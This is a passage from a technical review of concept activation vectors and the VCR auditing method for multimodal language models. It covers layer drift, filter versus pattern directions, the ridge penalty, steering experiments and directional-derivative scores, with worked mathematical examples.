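*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) finds that the directions of mathematical concepts drift across layers in four language models, even though each layer only adds to the residual stream. A concept's vectors at two adjacent layers have a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity fades over 10 or 11 layers. Control "pseudo-concepts" drift at the same rate, so the drift is a general property of the residual stream. Which concepts lie close together hardly changes between layers, although using the same texts at every layer may exaggerate that stability. If LMMs behave similarly, an auditor can't reuse a direction from layer 23 at layer 15, but the directions for similar words should still be close together at each layer.

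Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether directions at two layers of an image classifier can ever be equivalent. Let $f$ be the function that turns activations at the earlier layer into activations at the later one. Directions $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ have the same effect if

$$f(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{v}_1) = f(\mathbf{a}) + \mathbf{v}_2 \quad \text{for every activation } \mathbf{a}.$$

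If $f$ is linear, such a $\mathbf{v}_2$ exists, but neural networks contain nonlinear steps. For example, in a single unit with $f(a) = \max(0, a)$, adding 1 to the input raises the output by 1 when $a = 2$ but changes nothing when $a = -3$, so no single $\mathbf{v}_2$ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a nonlinear $f$ can satisfy the condition only if its nonlinear part repeats exactly with period $\mathbf{v}_1$, which is very unlikely in a trained network. In a ResNet-50, even directions they optimised to match across layers left some error, although ordinary CAVs matched better than random vectors did.

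As a result, the same concept can seem to raise a class score at one layer and lower it at another. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic dataset of images containing shapes in various colours and textures. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, even though probes recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer analysed. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for "tiger" and "leopard" at the deepest layer tested but not at earlier ones, although the probes were again accurate throughout.

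To measure how common this is, they took the share $p$ of layers at which a concept scores higher than random CAVs do, and computed

$$S_{\text{consistent}} = |2(p - 0.5)|.$$

The result is 1 if the influence has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But 23% of the concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, which means that the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite direction to the rest.

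*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses such inconsistencies by aligning the CAVs from different layers and fusing them into one. Nicolson and colleagues instead recommend fitting CAVs at several layers and comparing the results, which seems better for an audit because the disagreement stays visible. With VCR, this would also take little extra compute, because one forward pass through the LMM computes the activations at every layer and one backward pass can provide all the gradients. Janizek and colleagues nevertheless base each of their rankings on a single layer.

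### Directions that mix concepts or positions

A direction can also mix two concepts that occurred together in the model's training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained classifiers on three versions of Elements. When colours and shapes were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two directions became slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost identical. Even in the first version, the direction for "red" pointed away from those for "green" and "blue". Each shape has only one colour, so the direction for "red" also represents "not green" and "not blue".

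In the second version, red seemed to raise the score for "striped triangles", a class that depends only on texture and shape. The model recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use colour. This accuracy doesn't prove their conclusion, because everything red was a triangle and the model could have used redness as extra evidence without making mistakes. But the CAV score alone can't show whether the model used colour either. The same could happen with ink and suspicious-looking lesions, and better concept labels wouldn't prevent it if the LMM itself represents the two together.

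The choice of negative images also matters. In a test on melanoma, Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs for a skin classifier with 70 images per concept. With random images as negatives, the probes for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the CAV for "regular vascular structures" then resembled only the CAV for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both concepts used the same negative images, and they don't think either set of medical CAVs gives meaningful scores.

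VCR uses the photographs with low scores for "ink" as negative examples instead of a separate negative group, so the choice of probe images affects every direction. The "ink" direction would represent a different contrast in a set of only pre-biopsy close-ups than in a set that also includes ordinary snapshots.

A concept's direction can also encode where the concept appears in the image. The activations of a convolutional network form a grid that corresponds to regions of the image, so Nicolson and colleagues could see which regions a CAV depends on. They fitted separate CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for left stripes scored high, while the one for right stripes often had no significant effect.

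VCR's vector comes from a text position and has no such grid, so an auditor can't check its directions in this way. The vector may still encode where things are in the image. In a preliminary experiment with a vision transformer, where the grid method doesn't work either, the scores also varied with location, though less than in a ResNet-50. If the ink in the probe photographs is nearly always to the right of the lesion, the "ink" direction may partly represent that location. Adding mirrored copies of the images could reduce the problem. In the melanoma test, random flips made the CAVs for dark borders, dark corners and rulers more accurate.

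### Fitting the direction with ridge regression

Traditional CAVs separate images with a concept from images without it. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the official code mainly uses logistic regression for this, and a simpler variant takes the difference between the two groups' average activations. VCR's labels are graded, so it uses linear regression instead. Let $\mathbf{y}_k$ be the column of labels for word $k$. VCR chooses the weights that minimise

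$$\|A\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{y}_k\|^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|^2,$$

and scales them to length one to obtain the CAV. The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over the images. The second is a penalty on large weights, with a strength set by the positive number $\lambda$. This method is called ridge regression.

Without the penalty, the problem would have no unique solution, because there are about 2,000 weights but only 328 labels to predict. Suppose some $\mathbf{w}$ predicts all the labels perfectly, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be a vector perpendicular to all 328 activations. Then $\mathbf{w} + \mathbf{u}$ gives the same predictions but points in a different direction, and there are at least 1,672 independent choices of $\mathbf{u}$. The penalty excludes them all, because adding $\mathbf{u}$ makes the weight vector longer without reducing the error.

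With so many weights, a probe could typically fit 328 random numbers just as well, so a small error on the images used for fitting is no evidence that the LMM represents the concept. Such evidence requires testing the probe on new images, and Janizek and colleagues don't report how well their probes do on such a test.

The solution has a closed form, which also explains the method's speed. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective with respect to $\mathbf{w}$ is zero:

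$$2A^{\top}(A\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{y}) + 2\lambda\mathbf{w} = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\mathbf{w} = A^{\top}\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ with $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = (\mathbf{y} - A\mathbf{w})/\lambda$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $(AA^{\top} + \lambda I)\boldsymbol{\alpha} = \mathbf{y}$, and therefore

$$\mathbf{w} = A^{\top}(AA^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $AA^{\top}$ is the 328 × 328 matrix of inner products between the images' activations. Since $\mathbf{w} = A^{\top}\boldsymbol{\alpha}$, each word's direction is a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{a}_i$ of the same 328 activations, where $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the activation for image $i$ and only the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the word. The 20,000 directions therefore span at most 328 dimensions, as do the columns of labels. If none of the photographs shows ink, the direction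 for "ink" reflects whatever else makes the CLIP scores vary.

The choice of $\lambda$ affects where the direction points. One can split the activations into perpendicular directions $\mathbf{p}_j$, each with a size $\sigma_j$ that measures how large the activations are along it (a singular value decomposition). With $\mathbf{q}_j$ as the matching pattern across the images, the solution becomes

$$\mathbf{w} = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j^2 + \lambda}\,(\mathbf{q}_j^{\top}\mathbf{y})\,\mathbf{p}_j.$$

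If $\lambda$ is very small, the fraction is close to $1/\sigma_j$. Directions along which the activations are tiny then get the largest factors, so noise in the labels can strongly affect the result. If $\lambda$ is very large, the fraction is close to $\sigma_j/\lambda$, and the directions with the largest $\sigma_j$ dominate. Scaling the vector to length one doesn't change these relative weights. Janizek and colleagues don't give the value of $\lambda$ they used. For any value, the regression fits a direction that predicts the labels, and this direction may differ from the one in which the activations move when ink appears.

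### Why extra words cost so little

The labels appear only as the last factor in the closed form. VCR can therefore compute $A^{\top}(AA^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}$ once and multiply it by the whole label table $Y$ to get the weights for every word. For 20,000 words this takes about 13 billion multiplications, which is well under a second of work for the NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card that Janizek and colleagues used. Logistic regression has no closed form and would need a separate iterative fit for each word.

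This is why extra words added only seconds to a run. Loading the LMM and running it on the images took most of the time. In further runs with 1,000 words and 50, 100 and 200 images, the time grew linearly with the number of images.

Repeating the analysis on resampled images needn't take long either. For chest radiographs, Janizek and colleagues ran the whole procedure with 25 random splits of the data. If each run took 60 to 90 seconds, as for the skin photographs, all 25 would take 25 to 38 minutes. Storing the activations and gradients would shorten this, because they are the same in every split for a given image and prompt, and only the quick fits would need repeating.

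### The missing intercept

Linear regression usually includes an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. VCR's published formula has none, although CLIP scores are far from zero even for images that lack the concept. In the earlier example with three photographs, the labels for "ink" were 0.22, 0.18 and 0.17. Their average is 0.19, and the information about ink is in the small differences from that average, which are 0.03, −0.01 and −0.02. The cosine between the "ink" and "hair" columns is 0.98, but it falls to −0.47 after subtracting each column's average.

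Without an intercept, the probe has to produce the average of 0.19 from the activations too. If $c$ is the average label and $\mathbf{r}$ contains the differences from it, the closed form splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w} = c\,A^{\top}(AA^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{1} + A^{\top}(AA^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{r},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The first part points in the same direction for every word, so it pulls all the CAVs towards each other.

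How much this matters depends on the activations and on $\lambda$. Suppose that each activation has just two numbers. The first is $m$ for every photograph, and the second is $s$ with ink and $-s$ without it. Half of the $N$ photographs show ink, and the labels are $c + \delta$ with ink and $c - \delta$ without. The weights are then

$$w_1 = \frac{N m c}{N m^2 + \lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{N s \delta}{N s^2 + \lambda}.$$

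Only the second number is related to ink, and with an unpenalised intercept $w_1$ would be zero. Let $c = 0.19$, $\delta = 0.02$, $m = 10$ and $s = 1$. With a very weak penalty, the weights are 0.019 and 0.020, and the CAV's cosine with the true ink direction is 0.72. The cosine drops to 0.47 with $\lambda = N$ and approaches 0.01 with a very strong penalty. If $m$ is 100 instead, the cosine under a weak penalty is above 0.99, so omitting the intercept has almost no effect. The vectors that VCR reads all come from the same word at the end of the same prompt, so they may well share a large component.

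This problem may not have occurred in practice. Janizek and colleagues describe their probes only as linear models with L2 regularisation (the penalty above), and common software, such as the ridge regression in scikit-learn, adds an intercept by default. In their synthetic tests, VCR usually gave opposite signs to two features with opposite effects, which would be unlikely if all the CAVs pointed roughly the same way. Anyone who implements VCR from the published formula should still subtract the average from each column of $A$ and $Y$ before fitting, which has the same effect as an unpenalised intercept.

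## Whether the fitted direction matches the concept's effect on the model

VCR measures how fast the output changes as the activation moves along a word's CAV. For the word "ink", this is the effect of ink only if the CAV points in the direction the activation moves when ink appears in a photograph. Ridge regression doesn't guarantee that it does.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in image classifiers. They use "filter" for the direction that best predicts a concept and "pattern" for the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. The distinction comes from neuroimaging, where researchers face the same problem when interpreting the weights of models that decode brain signals.

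### Filter and pattern

Both directions come from a regression on the same data, the activation matrix $A$ and the column $\mathbf{t}$ of concept labels. The filter predicts the labels from the activations, as VCR's ridge regression does. The pattern predicts the activations from the labels:

$$\min_{\mathbf{h},\,\mathbf{b}}\; \|A - \mathbf{t}\mathbf{h}^{\top} - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{b}^{\top}\|^2.$$

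Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the pattern, $\mathbf{b}$ contains the intercepts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The pattern regression splits into a separate small regression for each number in the activation, so its solution is simple:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\sum_i (\mathbf{a}_i - \bar{\mathbf{a}})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}.$$

If the labels are 1 and 0, this is the average activation of images with the concept minus that of images without it. The formula also works with graded labels such as CLIP scores.

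Without a ridge penalty, the two directions are related by

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{filt}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{h}_{\text{pat}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot and more to those in which they vary little. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain that an accurate reading of one concept has to cancel interference from everything else that moves the activations. Filter and pattern coincide for every concept only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

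### A probe that gets the sign wrong

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Ink raises the first by 4 and leaves the second alone, so the pattern points along $(1, 0)$. Other differences between the photographs, such as lighting, make both numbers vary, with covariance

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The positive entries off the diagonal mean that the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. A high first number can therefore come from ink or from bright lighting. The second number helps to tell which, because lighting raises it and ink doesn't, so a good probe subtracts part of it. Consider weights of the form $(1, w_2)$. They all produce the same gap between photographs with and without ink, but the variance of the probe's output within each group is $2 + 2w_2 + 2w_2^2$. This is smallest at $w_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the probe points along $(2, -1)$. The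 formula gives the same answer:

$$C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(One can use $C$ here instead of the full covariance $\Sigma$ because the variation caused by ink changes only the length of the result.) If the variation is Gaussian and half the photographs show ink, the probe detects ink better than the first number alone, classifying 95% of the photographs correctly compared with 92%.

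Now let the LMM's score for "malignant" have the gradient $(1, 3)$, so that it rises by 1 per unit of the first number and by 3 per unit of the second. A step of length one in the direction in which ink moves the activation changes the score by

$$(1, 3)\cdot(1, 0) = +1.$$

The same step along the probe's direction changes it by

$$(1, 3)\cdot\frac{(2, -1)}{\sqrt{5}} = -0.45.$$

Ink makes the answer "malignant" more likely, but an auditor who relies on the probe would conclude that ink makes it less likely. Moving along the probe's direction lowers the second number, which ink never does, and this model's answer depends strongly on that number.

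The two directions in the example are 27 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.89, but the angle can be much larger. If the variance of the activations is $\kappa$ times as large along one direction as along another, the cosine can fall as low as $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, or about 0.2 for $\kappa = 100$.

### Tests on altered images

Pahde and colleagues first tested this on simulated activations, using a linear classifier that does not respond to the concept. They rotated the variation unrelated to the concept and each time refitted two directions, one using the pattern and the other using a support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier that researchers most often use for CAVs. The measured sensitivity stayed at zero for the pattern but changed with the rotation for the SVM, even though the classifier under study stayed the same.

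They then trained three networks, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, on images in which they controlled the concept:

- In a collection of 25,331 skin images, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images.
- In 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the networks had to sort into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- They generated synthetic birds in ten classes. A single part defined each class, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random.

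Each test image had a copy that differed only in the concept. The difference between the two activations is the true direction for that image, and the fitted direction's score is its cosine with the true direction, averaged over all images. In VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the SVM filter in every convolutional layer and on all three datasets, while the filter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations before fitting improved the filters, but they still did worse than the pattern. The definitions nearly imply this result, because the average of the true directions is itself a difference in means, so the effect on sensitivity scores is more informative.

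Pahde and colleagues computed TCAV scores on the birds because a network can recognise each class only by its defining part. The TCAV score is the share of images for which a step along the CAV raises the class score, and 0.5 means no consistent influence. They measured each score's distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. The pattern reached that maximum in all three networks, while filters from four kinds of linear model, including ridge regression, reached it only in ResNet18. In VGG16, the SVM filter gave a negative sensitivity for a wing that defined its class. The distance measure may understate such errors, because a score of 0, which means the sign is wrong for every image, is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1.

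Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to try to remove the timestamp shortcut. They trained the networks further with a penalty on the derivative along the fitted direction, then measured how much of VGG16's output a saliency method attributed to the timestamp. This share was 62% before the correction, 26% after it with the pattern, and 54% to 60% with the four filters, so correcting with the filters left most of the dependence in place. The other two networks showed much smaller differences.

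Pahde and colleagues recommend using filters to decide whether an image shows a concept, but advise against using them to measure or remove the concept's influence.

### How the ridge penalty changes the direction

VCR's probes are filters, but the ridge penalty moves them towards the pattern. Suppose the data are centred, so that each column of $A$ and the labels average zero. When $\lambda$ is very large, $AA^{\top}$ is negligible next to $\lambda I$ in the closed form $\mathbf{w} = A^{\top}(AA^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{t}$, so $\mathbf{w}$ approaches $A^{\top}\mathbf{t}/\lambda$. Since $A^{\top}\mathbf{t}$ is the numerator of the pattern formula, the probe direction approaches the pattern direction when both are scaled to length one.

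In the example with ink, the probe points along $(2 + \lambda/N,\; -1)$, where $N$ is the number of images. The measured effect then depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda/N$ | Probe direction | Measured effect on "malignant" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | −0.45 |
| 1 | (3, −1) | 0 |
| 8 | (10, −1) | +0.70 |
| 98 | (100, −1) | +0.97 |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | +1 |

The same model and photographs give a negative effect, no effect or a positive one, depending on $\lambda$. A value of $\lambda$ is large if $\lambda/N$ is large compared with the variance of the activations. If every activation were ten times as large, $\lambda$ would have to be a hundred times as large to give the same direction.

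Janizek and colleagues don't give the value of $\lambda$ in their description of VCR, so we can't tell where their CAVs lie between filter and pattern. An auditor could use their public code to repeat a ranking with several values of $\lambda$ and see which words keep the same rank and sign.

An experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests that the choice can matter a great deal. They defined a family of directions that runs from the probe through the difference in means and beyond. For a given $\gamma$, the direction is the unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ that maximises

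$$R^2(\mathbf{v})\,V(\mathbf{v})^{\gamma},$$

where $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the label and the activation along $\mathbf{v}$, and $V$ is the variance of the activation along $\mathbf{v}$. At $\gamma = 0$ only prediction counts, which gives the unpenalised probe. At $\gamma = 1$ the solution is the difference in means. For very large $\gamma$ it approaches the direction of greatest variance, whatever the labels. Setting the derivative to zero shows that for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 these are exactly the ridge directions, with $\lambda/N = \gamma V/(1-\gamma)$.

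Fel and colleagues tested the family of probes on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. In the training images, every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier could succeed by looking only at the background. They trained classifiers on the activations of a frozen vision model and penalised any dependence on the fitted background direction. If the direction is right, the classifier has to use the bird, so it should do well even on the hardest combination of bird and background. With the $\gamma = 0$ probe, accuracy on that combination was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with $\gamma$ and levelled off between $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. In their main experiments with this frozen model, they used the difference in means, and accuracy was above 94%.

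### When the difference in means misleads

The difference in means also has a weakness. Fel and colleagues assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the images used to estimate its direction. They could arrange this by showing each bird on both backgrounds. But in ordinary skin photographs, ink appears mostly on suspicious lesions, so the difference between the average activations with and without ink also reflects whatever makes a lesion suspicious.

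In the made-up network from the first section, $a_1$ tracks ink and $a_2$ tracks irregularity. The score is $S = 3a_2$, so ink has no effect on it. Suppose $a_1$ is 1 with ink and 0 without, and $a_2$ is 0.4 higher on average for marked lesions. The difference in means is then $(1, 0.4)$. Moving the activation by this difference raises the score by 1.2, so an auditor would wrongly report that the score depends on ink. A probe can predict ink from $a_1$ alone, so its direction is $(1, 0)$, which correctly gives an effect of zero.

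A very strong ridge penalty would therefore not make VCR reliable, because it would replace errors from cancelling other variation with errors from concepts that occur together. Better-matched images would avoid the problem. If both groups contain equally suspicious lesions, or if each photograph has a copy with the ink edited out, the irregularity cancels in the subtraction and the difference in means isolates the ink.

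### Colour swaps in multimodal models

Researchers can check a direction by steering, which means changing the activations along it while the model runs, and seeing whether the output changes as expected. In the earlier experiments, Rajaram and colleagues and Khayatan and colleagues successfully steered LMMs with differences between average activations, but neither group compared these with probe directions on the same task.

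Savietto and colleagues made such a comparison for six colours in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They worked with the image tokens at the point where these enter the language model. For each colour they computed a centroid direction by averaging the tokens that show the colour, subtracting the average over all tokens and scaling the result to length one. They also trained a probe to detect the colour. To make a red object look blue to the model, they changed every image token $\mathbf{h}$ to

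$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}})\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}} + (\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_{\text{red}})\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{blue}}.$$

This removes the part of the token that lies along the red direction and adds the same amount along the blue direction. They did this for 60 real photographs, ten per colour, and asked the model for the object's colour. Over 300 swaps, the model named the new colour in these shares of cases:

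| Direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe after PCA | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The probes detected concepts in new synthetic images with 99.6% to 100% accuracy, but in two of the three models, their directions almost never changed the answer. The middle row shows the results after Savietto and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main directions that a set of probe vectors has in common. PCA helped in all three models and outperformed the centroids in InternVL2.5, so the probes contained useful directions along with a component that did not help.

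The comparison isn't a clean test of filters against patterns, because more than the fitting rule differed. The probes learned from scenes with many coloured shapes, whereas the centroids came from images of a single shape. The probes also had an unusual form. For $L$ image tokens, each probe used one vector $\mathbf{u}$ both to weight the tokens and to read the weighted average:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{h}_t^{\top}\mathbf{u}}}{\sum_{\tau=1}^{L} e^{\mathbf{h}_\tau^{\top}\mathbf{u}}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\!\Big(w\sum_{t=1}^{L}\alpha_t\,\mathbf{h}_t^{\top}\mathbf{u} + b\Big).$$

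Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the result into a probability. (The published weights also contain a constant in the exponent, which cancels.) Such a probe can succeed with a direction that picks out a few informative tokens, even if the colour shifts most tokens in a different direction.

A further experiment shows how much the probe's form matters. Savietto and colleagues fitted directions for 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square", and used them to swap one object for another in synthetic scenes. A swap counted only if the model reported the new object, no longer reported the old one and still answered correctly about a third object. In Qwen2.5-VL, the original probes succeeded in 0.0% of cases, simpler probes that averaged all the image tokens in 53.5%, and centroids in 78.1%. The simpler probes were worse detectors, with 88.3% accuracy on new images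 against 99.9% for the original probes. They succeeded in 2.9% of swaps in InternVL2.5, against 35.9% for centroids, and in 10.4% in Gemma 3, against 75.3%.

Some swaps may also have failed because they changed the activations too little. The swap moves each token by an amount that depends on its component along the old colour's direction, and a filter can point in a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Savietto and colleagues did not try larger steps. VCR scales its directions to length one and measures a rate of change, so a small component would not affect its score in the same way. A failed swap is therefore weaker evidence against a VCR score than it might appear from the table.

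Centroids do not work for every concept either. Savietto and colleagues used centroids to try to change the shape of objects in real photographs, and succeeded in 19.7% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL, 1.1% in InternVL2.5 and 25.8% in Gemma 3. They suggest that flat synthetic shapes have too little in common with the shapes of real objects. If so, a different fitting rule would not help.

### A guarantee for the difference in means, and its limits

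In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered six LMMs from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families with differences in means. As in VCR, they read the residual stream at the last prompt token. They justify their choice of direction with a theorem from earlier work by Nora Belrose.

The theorem assumes that the model reads the concept with a linear detector $\eta(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$, whose weights the researcher doesn't know. The detector only has to achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The loss function must be convex, and it must never increase when the detector's output moves towards the correct label. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, then

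$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta} > 0.$$

To see why, suppose $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}$ were zero or negative. The detector's average output would then be no higher for images with the concept than for those without it. Because the loss is convex, replacing each output with its group's average cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing the two averages with one constant between them cannot raise it either, since this moves each average towards its group's correct label or leaves it unchanged. The detector would do no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

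Adding $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to an activation therefore raises the output of every detector that meets the conditions. A step in any other direction lowers the output of at least one such detector, so a researcher who knows nothing more about $\mathbf{w}$ should choose $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. But the theorem guarantees only that the output rises, and the rise can be arbitrarily small. It doesn't show that the answer "malignant" depends on the detector. It also doesn't separate concepts that occur together. If marked lesions are more irregular, a detector of irregularity predicts the ink labels better than a constant guess, so adding the ink vector raises its output too.

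### Results by type of concept and layer

Deng and colleagues computed each vector from 100 pairs of images with and without the concept, and added it at one layer at a time while the model described images. GPT-4o judged whether the concept appeared in the text. The success rates below are for the best layer, averaged over the six models:

| Concept | Images compared | Success | Faithfulness ratio | Most effective layers in Gemma 3 |
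|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Same photo with the object edited out | 58.7% | 0.88–0.98 | Middle and final |
| Visual styles | Same picture in its original style | 25.7% | 0.85–0.97 | Spread widely |
| Emotions | Scenes that evoke contentment | 75.4% | 0.85–0.94 | Middle |
| Abstract concepts | Photos of the opposite, such as war for peace | 25.3% | 0.78–0.88 | Late |

The faithfulness ratio compares the effect of the vector with that of the concept in a real image. Let $z(x)$ be the logit of the concept's word for image $x$, and $z_{\mathbf{v}}(x)$ the logit after adding the vector. With $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ as the images with and without the concept, the ratio is

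$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i \big[z_{\mathbf{v}}(x_i^{-}) - z(x_i^{-})\big]}{\sum_i \big[z(x_i^{+}) - z(x_i^{-})\big]}.$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means that adding the vector changes the logit by as much, on average, as showing the model the concept. The high values are informative only at layers followed by substantial computation. At the last layer, ignoring rescaling, a logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Adding the average difference in activations between the two sets of images therefore reproduces the average difference in logits exactly, so $\rho$ is 1 whatever distinguishes the sets.

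The effective layers also differed between model families, although they were similar in the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. VCR usually reads activations at the final block, and a direction fitted there can miss the layers where steering works best. Adding a vector worked better when the model processed a real scene than when it processed a blank white image or random noise, so an auditor should steer on the photographs of interest.

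When Deng and colleagues subtracted an object's vector, the models mentioned the object much less often. But in the deeper layers, the logit of the object's name rose enough to multiply the word's unnormalised probability by a million or more. They suggest that cross-attention kept supplying visual evidence and the model overcompensated. The Qwen and Gemma models they tested have no separate cross-attention layers, although ordinary attention to the image tokens could play a similar role. The subtraction may instead have pushed the activations far outside their normal range. In either case, the text and the logit moved in opposite directions, so a steering check should record both.

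Deng and colleagues did not test probe directions, so their results show that differences in means can work in LMMs but not that they work better than ridge probes.

### What this means for VCR

Neither LMM study included VCR, its ridge probes or OpenFlamingo, but the formulas still apply to VCR because a lightly penalised ridge probe is a filter in any model. VCR has only 328 images for estimating how activations of about 2,000 numbers each vary. In simulations, Pahde and colleagues found that filters depend on the penalty and the random seed, especially when data are scarce. VCR usually gets the sign right in its own synthetic tests, so most directions there aren't completely reversed. But skin photographs contain many more sources of variation that a probe might cancel.

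An auditor can check for this problem with little extra computation. Multiplying the centred activations by the centred label table once gives the pattern directions for all 20,000 words, and VCR already uses the gradients needed to score them. A word that scores high with both the fitted and pattern directions is a stronger candidate than one whose sign changes. Both scores can still be wrong if concepts occur together or the CLIP labels are bad. For a few top words, the auditor could edit the concept out of some photographs, subtract the edited photographs' activations from the originals', and average the differences. If ink raises the probability of "malignant", adding its average difference to the activations of unmarked photographs should raise it too, and by more than adding random vectors of the same length.

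## Measuring how the output responds to a concept direction

To measure how the LMM's answer responds to a direction such as "ink", VCR first has to turn the answer into a number.

### The task score

That number is the task score. For skin photographs, Janizek and colleagues use the length-normalised log-probability of "malignant". If the word consists of $L$ tokens, the score for image $I_i$ is

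$$S_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(\text{token } t \mid I_i,\ \text{prompt},\ \text{earlier tokens}).$$

Without the factor $1/L$, long answers would tend to score lower because they have more token probabilities to multiply. With it, the score is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The factor can change which answer scores higher. Suppose "malignant" has two tokens with probabilities 0.30 and 0.90, and "benign" is one token with probability 0.40. The model is more likely to write "benign" (0.40 against 0.27), but "malignant" scores higher with the factor because its geometric mean is 0.52, against 0.40 for "benign".

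### The derivative along a concept direction

Let $\mathbf{a}_i$ be the activation for image $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_k$ the CAV for word $k$, scaled to length one. The concept sensitivity for this image is the directional derivative

$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{S(\mathbf{a}_i + \varepsilon\mathbf{v}_k) - S(\mathbf{a}_i)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla S(\mathbf{a}_i)^{\top}\mathbf{v}_k.$$

Kim and colleagues used the same derivative for image classifiers, with a class logit as the score. VCR averages it over all $N$ probe images:

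$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(\mathbf{a}_i)^{\top}\mathbf{v}_k = \bar{\mathbf{g}}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_k,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is the average gradient. The second equality holds because the CAV is the same for every image. The whole ranking therefore compares 20,000 directions with one vector, and differences between images drop out. If ink raises the score on pale skin and lowers it equally on dark skin, its average is zero. Janizek and colleagues partly avoid this by running VCR separately for lighter and darker skin.

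The derivative gives the change in log-probability per unit of distance in activation space, but the activations of photographs can vary widely along one direction and hardly at all along another. Suppose the derivative is 0.5 for "ink" and 0.1 for "hair", and the standard deviations along the two directions are 0.1 and 2. A typical difference between photographs, one standard deviation, then changes the log-probability by 0.05 for ink and 0.2 for hair, so hair has the larger effect despite its smaller derivative.

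VCR may include a correction for this. In their appendix on chest radiographs, Janizek and colleagues mention weighted directional derivatives and concept weights calculated "from empirical variance", but they don't define the weights, and their main formula doesn't include them. The appendix on synthetic images adds only that the weights come from the table of CLIP similarities, so they probably measure how much the labels vary, which can differ from how much the activations vary along the CAV. Positive weights can change a word's rank but not the sign of its score, so the published formula alone isn't enough to reproduce the rankings.

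### The average and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues' TCAV score instead counts how often the derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{i : \nabla S(\mathbf{a}_i)^{\top}\mathbf{v} > 0\}}{N}.$$

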